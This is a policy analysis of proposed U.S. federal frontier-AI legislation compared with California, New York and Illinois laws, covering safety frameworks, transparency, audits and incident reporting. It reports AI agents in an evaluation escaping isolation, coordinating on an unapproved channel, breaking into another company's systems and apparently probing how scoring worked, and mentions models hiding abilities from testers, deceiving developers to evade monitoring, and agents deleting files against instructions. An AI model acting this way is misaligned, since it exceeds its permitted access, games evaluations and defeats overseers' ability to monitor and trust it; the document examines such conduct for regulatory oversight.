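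| Research lab with $5 billion in AI spending over three years and no revenue | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| AI company with $10 billion in yearly revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over three years | Large developer | Very large developer |

The industrial group would no longer need a safety plan, even though a company with ample money but a small AI budget may well have a weaker safety staff than a specialist lab. The research lab with no revenue is a gap in both laws, and perhaps a more serious one. Because it sells nothing, such a lab could spend billions on a model that it uses only internally without needing a safety plan, though it would still have to report incidents.

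The federal test works better for fast-growing companies. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. That nine-month delay is long in an industry where revenue can multiply within a year. The FRONTIER Act applies its test on the first day of every month. Once the first year after enactment has passed, a lab that crosses the threshold has 90 days to publish its plan.

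The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It also requires the official to set them at the level best suited to covering the models and companies that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Those improvements let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If a dangerous model ever took only 10^25 operations to train, covering it would require a new act of Congress. Newsom objected in 2024 that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the largest. That objection would apply more strongly to this bill than to SB 53, under which a state department can at least recommend new definitions.

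The federal definition of a frontier developer also omits the state definition's reference to intention. A bill in the New York State Senate and a similar one in the Massachusetts Legislature cover a person who has begun to train a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Under the House text, a developer halfway through a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 could argue that it has not yet begun a frontier model, because the bill defines one by the computing that went into it. Starting such a run is probably enough to be covered, since the definition also mentions initiating the training, but the state wording weakens that argument further.

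### Safety frameworks

The bill's framework duty is the part closest to California's law. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan on much the same topics, and review it every year.

The important addition is a minimum standard. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue regulations that set minimum requirements for frameworks on every topic on the statutory list, and must then review them each year. A company with a thin plan could break the law by failing to meet these requirements, even if it had kept every promise in the plan. This is the bill's best answer to the complaint that the state laws reward vague commitments, but its effect would depend on the regulations, which a reluctant department could write loosely.

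The House bill's list of topics is slightly weaker than SB 53's, with nine topics instead of ten. It splits California's topic on thresholds in two and omits two others: the protections a company applies when a model crosses a threshold, and the management of risks from using models internally. The second omission matters less because the bill still requires companies to consider internal use when they review test results and to send the department a summary of internal risks, normally every three months.

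The missing topic on protections looks like an accident, because two of the remaining topics refer to "such mitigation" as if an earlier item on mitigation were still on the list. The closest remaining language is a reference to general methods for reducing risk. A company could argue that it need not describe any particular safeguard, although the bill's definition of a framework does include protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could probably fix the gap by regulation, but a company that disliked the regulation could cite the statute's wording to challenge it.

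The House text is also weaker on changes to the plan. California's 30-day deadline for material changes covers both the new version and its justification, but the House text sets a deadline only for the justification. It requires companies to publish the updated plan after the annual review and gives no date for changes made at other times. Under a literal reading, a company could weaken its plan in February, publish its justification in March, and leave the new text unpublished for months. To prevent this, a department might argue that the general duty to publish a framework also covers updated versions.

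The plans would have to cover more dangers than under state law. The federal definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to the state list and replaces "expert-level" help with any help that "is not publicly available". Suppose criminals used a model to write an attack program that shut down hospitals and caused 60 deaths, while people directed every step. The federal definition would cover this attack. SB 53 would not, because its weapons clause omits cyber weapons and its cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This is a useful correction that the states could adopt, given the attention to models' hacking abilities in 2026.

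The July text also moved closer to the state laws by restoring the requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident. The June draft had left it out, as the Future of Privacy Forum noticed. That omission would have let the law count harms that built up slowly over many events. Under the July text, a fraud model that took a few thousand dollars from each of a million people would again fall outside the definition, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

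### Transparency reports and false statements

Most of the federal transparency report repeats state law, which already requires the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The House text also requires every frontier developer to include catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, while the states require only large developers to include summaries. The effect on small companies is modest, because the clause covers only assessments made under a framework, and small companies need not have one.

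Two changes could leave the public knowing less. One lets a developer delay publishing the report if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary at once, but need not publish it until it releases the model on other terms. SB 53 has no such clause. A lab that gave a model with strong hacking abilities to 50 banks and power companies under secrecy agreements would have to send its report only to the government. The secrecy may be sensible in that case, but the public would get reports on the most dangerous models later.

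The other change concerns what counts as a substantial modification. California leaves this largely to the developer, which must explain its criteria in its framework. The federal bill defines the term and requires the Under Secretary to issue criteria, which should make companies more consistent. But the definition refers to a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, and does not mention further training that makes the model more capable. A developer could retrain a model, offer it in the same way under the same name, and claim that its deployment had not changed. The Under Secretary's criteria could address this, or a court could treat the retrained model as a new one.

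The House bill's rule on false statements is much narrower than SB 53's. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models in any setting, and forbids large developers from misleading about their compliance with their own frameworks. The House text covers only statements in a transparency report, and only those the developer makes knowingly. If a company falsely told reporters that it had tested whether a model would help with nerve agents, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. The federal clause would not apply, although general fraud or consumer-protection law might. The clause also would not cover a careless but sincere error in a report.

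The California law and the House bill both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption matters in California because it separates honest mistakes from violations. In the House bill, the word "knowingly" already excludes most honest mistakes, so the exemption adds little. It appears to be left over from a broader ban that the drafters narrowed without revisiting the exemption.

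### Redactions

Both laws let developers remove sensitive material from what they publish. The state grounds are trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. The federal bill adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This addition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a safety plan, which largely describes how the company prevents risks. A company should hide some mechanisms, such as exactly how a filter recognizes a request for a pathogen's genetic sequence, but the trade-secret and public-safety grounds already protect those.

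The House bill also gives companies more room to redact than SB 53 does. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect the listed interests, while the House bill lets a developer redact to protect them without a necessity test. The House bill's section on IVO reports is stricter. It permits redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and lets officials challenge any they consider excessive.

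A developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The governor's rewrite of the RAISE Act removed a similar right of access from New York's text. After an incident, a federal official could read the responsible company's full plan the same day and compare it with what the company had done. That would be a substantial gain over the state laws, even if the public version ended up less detailed.

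### Registration, borrowed from New York

The June draft omitted the ownership and contact filing that New York and Illinois require of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July text added it.

Starting a year after enactment, the federal version would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The statement gives the company's names, its offices and three contacts, one of whom must answer official inquiries. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies will have none. The company renews the filing each year, or sooner if its details change or it transfers a frontier model, and pays a fee that covers the cost of the program.

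The clause does not let the Under Secretary reject a complete statement or examine the model first, so it falls short of a license. Its practical value is that officials dealing with an emergency would know which companies are covered, who owns them and whom to call.

The penalty for operating without a filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that by definition has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The company might also face the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day, which covers any violation of the same section, but the bill does not specify which amount applies.

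### Protection for employees

The June draft copied only part of the state whistleblower rules. It barred AI companies from punishing employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft left out the California and Illinois requirements that companies notify employees of their rights and provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

More importantly, Bullock points out that the draft did not protect an employee who reported a substantial and specific danger when no law had been broken. SB 53 protects such reports when the danger arises from a catastrophic risk. The difference is large because the field has so few binding rules that a company could create a serious danger while complying with all of them. An engineer who discovered that a model was hiding its abilities from testers might have no violation to report. Bullock notes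 that Trahan's office has signaled it may fix this.

### Errors in the July text

Apart from these choices, the House text contains plain mistakes. Some arose when drafters moved definitions from one format to another, and one affects the number the whole law depends on.

- The computing threshold appears as "10✖26", with a multiplication sign where the exponent should be. Ten times 26 is 260 operations, which every AI model passes in a tiny fraction of a second of training. The sponsors' own summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), has the correct figure of 10^26.
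- The definitions carry numbers, but other clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer depends on technical specifications in "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The letter l is the twelfth in the alphabet, and the twelfth definition is that of a frontier model. The other letters match in the same way, so an earlier version probably had lettered definitions.
- A clause requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable, but the subsection does not describe any summaries. State law does ask for summaries at that point, and the word seems to have outlived the phrase it came from.
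- The bill bars state attorneys general from suing a company while a federal suit over the same violation is under way, but it identifies the federal suit by citing the paragraph on state suits. The parallel clause in the section on IVOs has the right reference.
- The list of IVO duties that carry a penalty includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which a developer cannot violate. It omits the next subsection, on keeping records, which a developer can.

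The state bills avoid these errors in the same passages. New York's correctly cites "subdivision nine" for its threshold, and Massachusetts's cites its own lettered definition. The exponent seems to be a recurring problem, because legislative typesetting often loses superscripts. New York's bill prints the number as "10º26" and Massachusetts's as "10^26".

A court would very likely read past the first three errors. Congress clearly did not mean 260 operations, and a reader can find the right definitions by counting the letters. Mistakes that look deliberate are more troublesome. SB 53 treats companies as affiliates if one controls another, directly or indirectly. The House definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would exclude a technology group that owned an AI lab with no holding company in between, so the group's revenue and spending would not count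 toward the lab's thresholds. A judge might call that an oversight or might decide that Congress intended it. The missing topic on protections in the framework list raises the same difficulty.

These errors suggest that a bill drafted quickly after an incident could contain similar mistakes, even if it copies a state law. The sponsors had a negotiated state model, bipartisan agreement and about seven weeks between the June draft and the July text, roughly the time Congress might allow itself after an incident. Careful proofreading would catch most of the mistakes in a day or two, and the House's official version of H.R. 9925 may differ from a print made the day before introduction. Finding a narrowed definition of "affiliate" takes longer, because someone has to compare the bill with the state law line by line and decide whether each difference was intended.

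## Incident reporting in the state laws and the federal bills

Incident reporting is the part of these laws that matters most during an emergency, and small differences in wording can determine whether officials learn of an event at all. Under both the state laws and the federal bills, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must send a confidential report to a government office within a fixed time. The texts differ on what counts as an incident, how fast the report must arrive and who may read it. An event in July 2026 shows the practical effect of these differences.

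### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task of many steps on its own. OpenAI stated that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The evaluation tested how well an unreleased model could find and use security weaknesses.

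OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

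Nobody was injured, the attack began in a test, and a week passed before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Each of those facts affects whether and when a company would have to report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws list four events that are the same in substance. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them, that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

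The Future of Privacy Forum describes the state definitions as requiring actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. The deception item is an exception, since it requires only an increase in risk.

The federal drafters removed the injury requirement. The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also left out deception and added an item on failed safeguards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act restored the deception item and cut the one on failed safeguards.

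| Text | Model weights | Loss of control | Other events | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Access, change or theft that leads to death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception |
| June 2026 draft | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | "Loss of control" | "A failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" | No |
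| FRONTIER Act, July text | Same words as the June draft | "Loss of control" | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"; "deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" | Only for harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's November revision | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Adds near misses | No |

The injury requirement makes the state laws a poor source of early warning. Suppose thieves copied the weights of a model that could help them make a nerve agent. The state laws would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. Under either federal text, the theft itself would count as an incident. New York's bill had a similar rule before the governor's rewrite removed it.

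The June draft, by contrast, covered too much. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users regularly find phrasings that defeat the training, a practice known as jailbreaking. Each success is arguably a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if the user obtains only a rude joke. The July text solves that problem by deleting the item, but it also excludes some useful cases. If a company discovered that its filter for biological weapons had been off for a month, and no one had used the gap, the June draft would have required a report, while the July text probably would not.

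Neither federal text defines "loss of control". On a narrow reading, it means that the developer can no longer stop or correct a model. A broader reading would include any model that acts outside the limits its developer set, even if an engineer could halt it at once. Coding agents sometimes delete files or change settings against instructions, and on the broad reading each of those errors could be a reportable incident. A section of the U.S. House text lists the regulations that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must or may write. It covers safety plans, auditors, modifications and reporting formats, but gives no express power to define an incident. If the narrow reading is wrong, a company that relied on it might not find out until a court ruled.

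### Whether the break-in was reportable

In July 2026 SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Its items on model weights and loss of control apply only when someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The damage was far too small to count as a catastrophic risk, so the only remaining ground for a report was deception by the model.

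An official could argue that the evaluation exception does not cover the agents' conduct toward OpenAI. The exception covers only a test designed to elicit the behavior in question, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of the company running the test. The official would still have to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that catastrophic risk materially increased. METR's finding that isolated agents were trading messages on an unapproved board is some evidence of such deception, but agents might use an open channel without hiding anything. An attack by hundreds of agents with no person directing them could plausibly meet the risk requirement, since an autonomous cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct in the definition. The argument is respectable, but a company's lawyers could reasonably reject it.

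The New York and Illinois laws would give the same result from January 2027.

The case for reporting is much stronger under the FRONTIER Act, because loss of control does not require an injury and has no exception for tests. Agents that should have stayed inside a closed environment attacked another company, and their developer took a week to identify them as the source. OpenAI could reply that the models were breaking into systems because the evaluation told them to, and that it contained them once it knew. It could also argue that the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which would exclude an unreleased model under test. The argument about coverage is weak because the agents reached another company's systems over the internet, and because the bill's separate provisions on internal use would make little sense if it excluded unreleased models.

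The June draft would have covered the break-in most clearly, because the measures confining the agents had failed and the draft also included loss of control.

Another House bill would have excluded the breach. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside such a test, and that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. A testing exception makes sense because developers run tests to provoke bad behavior and should not have to report every time they succeed. A better exception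 would apply only while the behavior stays inside the test environment.

The next table assumes that the unreleased model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is probably true of a leading developer's newest models. The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

| Text | Was the break-in reportable? | Main reason | Deadline if reportable |
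|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not reportable, unless it counted as deception | No death or injury | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Same, had it been in force | No death or injury | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, had it been in force | No death or injury | 23 July |
| June 2026 draft | Clearly reportable | Failed safeguards and loss of control | 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Arguably reportable, and probably so | Loss of control, which the bill does not define | 23 July |
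| Trahan's November revision | Clearly reportable, if the text follows her summary | At least a near miss | No text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not reportable | Structured testing; unreleased model | None |

### Who has to report

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require every frontier developer to report incidents, including small developers that do not have to publish a safety plan. Under the June draft's revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no products could have lost its model's weights to a foreign intelligence service without having to report it. The July text dropped the test, which closed that gap.

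These laws require only the developer to report. If a bank runs an agent built on another company's model and the agent goes wrong, the bank has no duty to report, and the developer must report only once it learns of the problem. A victim such as Hugging Face has no duty as a victim either. But California and the FRONTIER Act let any member of the public submit a report, so Hugging Face could have used such a channel on 16 July, when it knew of the attack and OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents.

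Employees could also use the federal channel, but at some risk to their jobs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act lets any employee use the channel but omits the June draft's whistleblower title. The bill would not protect an OpenAI engineer from dismissal for reporting the break-in before the company did. This is a weakness in a system that depends on companies reporting on themselves. State whistleblower laws might help some employees, but under a bill meant to set a national standard, protection should not depend on where an engineer works.

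### When the clock starts and how long it runs

The state laws gave federal drafters two reporting deadlines to choose from, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would also have set a 15-day deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The federal drafters first followed California. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft gave developers 15 days from discovery to report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for AI testing and standards. The whole section would have lapsed after three years.

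Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act had the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's law. In their press release, archived by Capitol Releases, the sponsors credited feedback on the draft for sharper reporting provisions. They also quoted Charlie Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good but now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though with flaws. Another House bill, from Lieu and Moran, came out the same day with a 15-day deadline and a different department to receive the reports.

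From January 2027 a developer active in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway, so a federal deadline of the same length would add little burden. The main objection is that a company knows little after three days, but 15 days would not have been enough for a full account of the break-in either. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days later. Since an early report will be incomplete under any of these deadlines, it makes sense to ask for one quickly and for a fuller one later. The FRONTIER Act asks for a quick report and lets the developer amend it "as necessary", but sets no date for a follow-up.

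The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. The June draft counted from discovery, so a company that did not want to report could say that it was still investigating. The FRONTIER Act counts from the moment a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, OpenAI's clock would have started by 20 July at the latest, even though it had concluded only that its agents were probably responsible. It might have started earlier if staff had already seen records that pointed to the agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, within both deadlines. A stricter deadline would have changed little in this case, because the delay came from the week in which the company did not know.

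Developers might have no way to file the 72-hour report in the first months of a federal law, because they must use a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to build. If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027, the channel might not open until 31 July. This gap would be embarrassing in a law that Congress passed because of an incident. Congress could close it with one sentence naming an existing office, such as CAISI, as the temporary recipient.

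### The 24-hour rule for imminent danger

California, New York and both federal texts set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report these incidents to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction" rather than the Under Secretary.

The 24-hour rule in the state laws is narrower than it appears, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and most items on the state list of incidents require that a death, injury or catastrophe has already occurred. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them to attack a hospital, the danger would be imminent, but the rule would not apply until the first injury, unless the case involved a model deceiving its developer. Under the FRONTIER Act the theft alone is an incident, so the rule could give warning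 before anyone is hurt.

The federal version has faults of its own.

- The 72-hour rule starts when a developer has a reasonable belief, but the 24-hour rule starts only when it "discovers" an incident. A company could have strong evidence of a deadly threat and claim that it had not yet discovered one. The more urgent duty should not have the later start.
- The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger. A company could read this to mean that once it has called the police it need not report to the Commerce Department at all. Congress probably meant the urgent call to come on top of the ordinary report, but the text does not make that plain.
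- The bill does not name the agency. A developer in San Francisco whose model is attacking a power company in Ohio might call the local police, the Ohio authorities or the FBI, and could spend part of its 24 hours deciding.

The rule also covers only danger to people, so an attack that threatened to destroy billions of dollars of property without endangering anyone would fall under the ordinary 72-hour deadline.

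### Who receives the reports and who may read them

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to the new office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the June draft, reports would go to CAISI. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would go to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, a post the Secretary of Commerce would have to fill before reports could be reviewed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they would go to the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress enacted both House bills as introduced, a developer could owe one report to Commerce within 72 hours and another to Homeland Security within 15 days, in addition to any reports the states still required.

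Under the federal FRONTIER Act, a report must give only the date, the reason the event is a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation, the developer need not state who was harmed, what it has done to stop the problem, or whether the cause is likely to affect other companies' models. The reporting section also doesn't require the developer to warn the victim. A warning would have mattered in the July case, because Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but needed to know who had done it.

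The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Only staff "with a specific need to know" may see the reports. This secrecy is well justified because a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and companies are more likely to be candid if their reports are kept confidential.

State attorneys general are the main exception. The June draft let them sign up to receive the non-public material. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that with several enforcers, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July text keeps the option for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but attorneys general must sign up under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. An administration hostile to state enforcement could choose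 not to write the rules, which might leave states with no way to obtain the reports.

Sharing reports with the states also makes them harder to keep secret. If 30 attorneys general signed up, a description of an unfixed flaw would go to 30 more offices. The bill provides for secure transmission, but its need-to-know rule is addressed to the Under Secretary, not the states. A state's public-records law might cover its copy. California avoids this problem by exempting reports made under its own law from its records act. The federal bill's reporting section contains no similar exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, although that act already protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

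### What the public would learn

The public would learn very little from the incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must send Congress and the president a yearly report on the incidents the office has reviewed, starting by 1 January 2028. That report may contain only anonymized and combined information, and must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, a developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The bill does not require anyone to publish the yearly report. California's emergency office prepares a similar yearly summary from 2027.

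Anonymity is also hard to keep because so few companies train frontier models. A statement that one developer's agents had broken into an outside AI platform during a test would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. To keep the developer anonymous, officials would have to describe the incident so vaguely that other developers would learn nothing from it.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the July break-in as a reason for the bill. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, a federal official would have received a report of the incident, which is an improvement, but the report would have been confidential. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it. If a developer preferred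 to keep an incident quiet and the victim had not noticed it, the developer could comply fully with the FRONTIER Act, and the public would see at most an anonymous entry, perhaps more than a year later.

Congress could require a short public notice, with the dangerous details removed, once a weakness is fixed or after a set number of months. Neither the state laws nor the House bill requires such a notice.

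### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

The model in the July test was unreleased, so no transparency report would have described it. To cover the period before release, California and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send the government regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use can include having a model write the company's software, run its experiments or help train its successor.

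The normal interval is three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing. The FRONTIER Act allows another schedule only if the Under Secretary agrees, which makes it harder for a company to extend the interval to a year.

These summaries are too slow to serve as warnings, but they are useful as records. A developer that filed at the end of each quarter would have sent one on 30 June, before the attack, and the next on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. After the break-in, an official could have checked the June summary to see whether the company had considered that agents might escape a test, and how likely it had thought this was. If the company had rated the risk negligible, the official would have good reason to doubt its other ratings in the summary.

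The documents have two weaknesses. They summarize the company's own assessments, so they omit any danger the company has not assessed. Neither text makes clear whether testing a model counts as using it, so a developer could treat an evaluation as part of development and leave it out, even though the danger in July arose during an evaluation.

### The November additions and the problem of too many reports

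Trahan's 19 November section-by-section summary of her rewritten FRONTIER Act expands what companies must report to include near misses, as well as incidents that a developer should have known about. The bill's text has not been published, so its definitions are unknown.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would have been a near miss if OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' way out of the test environment and cut the connection before the agents reached anyone. Under the July text, a company could say that it had never lost control, because the controls worked in the end. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions because crashes are rare, and near misses reveal the same faults more often and with less harm. Trahan's change makes sense for much the same reason.

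The rule that starts the reporting clock when a developer should have known of an incident addresses a bad incentive. If the clock starts only when a company learns of an incident, a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. Under the new rule, officials could argue that any competent developer would have noticed 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages. They might start OpenAI's clock on 13 July, when the attack ended, or on 16 July, when Hugging Face went public. A deadline counted from 16 July would have expired on 19 July, the day before OpenAI worked out what had happened. A company cannot report an incident it does not know about, so in practice the rule would work as a penalty for poor monitoring. That seems fair if officials consider what a careful developer would have noticed at the time, but not if they rely on what a 37-day investigation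 later found.

Critics can reasonably object that broad definitions would bring in more reports than the receiving office could handle, as the June draft shows. Under that draft, a company whose models handle 500 million conversations a day, with safeguards that fail once in a million conversations, would arguably have had to report 500 failures a day, or more than 180,000 a year. A report of stolen model weights would be easy to miss among them. Companies that feared penalties would also report doubtful cases to be safe, and a company with something to hide might not mind the volume.

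The objection has much less force against the July text. Few companies have trained models above 10^26 operations. If 15 of them each filed one report a week, the office would receive 780 a year, which five reviewers could handle at three a week each. The bill also lets the Under Secretary leave reports from the public unread. That would limit the workload, but the office might then miss a report from an engineer with evidence.

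Requiring companies to report near misses could again produce too many reports, depending on how the drafters define the term. A coding agent's failed attempt to open a forbidden file could count as a near miss, and such attempts may happen thousands of times a day. The drafters could limit the term to events that would have been critical safety incidents if one more safeguard had failed, or to those that show a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the bill already uses for deception. They could also base both the form and the deadline of a report on severity. CSIS notes that California and the European Union's code of practice already tie their deadlines to severity. A developer could report a theft of weights or an escape from a test within 72 hours, and list less serious near misses in the summary it must already submit every three months.

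## Audits, penalties and emergency powers

AI companies write their own safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. California and New York give officials few ways to check these documents and no power to suspend a dangerous model. If Congress wanted these powers after an incident, it would have less state law to copy, because only Illinois requires outside audits and no state authorizes emergency orders. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and authorize emergency orders.

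### Checking compliance and judging the plan

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety plan, or judge whether the plan is good enough. Suppose a plan commits a company to one test of whether each new model helps people make biological weapons. If the company runs that test every time, an auditor checking only compliance will find nothing wrong, but an auditor judging the plan could conclude that the test is too weak to detect the danger. After an incident, the public would mostly want to know whether the precautions were good enough, which a compliance audit does not assess.

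The Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028, describes auditors' duties and qualifications in general terms. Bullock quotes the wording, under which auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Illinois gave no agency explicit power to define either phrase. Bullock's larger worry is that developers pay their own auditors, so audit firms will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks that eventually only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything.

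The FRONTIER Act uses much the same language to require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer. The House text forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The developer would still choose the auditor and could pick a more agreeable one the next year. The auditor could see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer could forbid note-taking and copying. The bill makes following the published plan a legal duty, and the attorney general could sue over deviations that an audit finds.

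For very large developers, the bill adds an assessment of adequacy, in which an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department would report at least every six months on whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster would pass easily because its expected loss is $5 billion, although many people would want the company to reduce that 1% chance first. The IVO would also have to set a value on human lives, and the bill gives no method for doing so.

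| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Question | Did the company follow its plan? | Are the plan and the company's precautions adequate? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest | Licensed IVOs |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months, and whenever the Under Secretary for AI Security orders one |
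| Attorney general's access | Redacted report | Full report on request |
| Immunity from lawsuits | No | Yes |

The attorney general's limited access looks like a mistake. The attorney general would sue a company for breaking its plan, but could demand only the redacted version of the report on whether the company did.

If an IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. Bullock criticized the June draft because a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then do nothing meaningful about the recommendations. The July text leaves that problem largely unsolved. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrections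 by regulation, but a court could find that the bill does not clearly grant that power.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned article on a risk-management site, describes the registry's standards as covering independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire a verifier, since a state report in November recommended mandatory verification as a further step. A federal drafter could therefore borrow California's rules on who may be an auditor, but would have to look to Illinois for a duty to hire one.

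### Whether enough auditors exist

The available evidence suggests that few firms could assess a frontier developer, though nobody appears to have published a count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, points out that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Unlike a financial auditor, who can check a company's accounts against established rules, an auditor judging whether a filter for biological weapons works well enough has no agreed test or passing score.

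The House drafters seem to have shared this concern. Under the June draft, every large developer would have needed an IVO within a year of enactment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July text limits the duty to very large developers and starts it a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. It also lets IVOs subcontract to specialists. Finally, it calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

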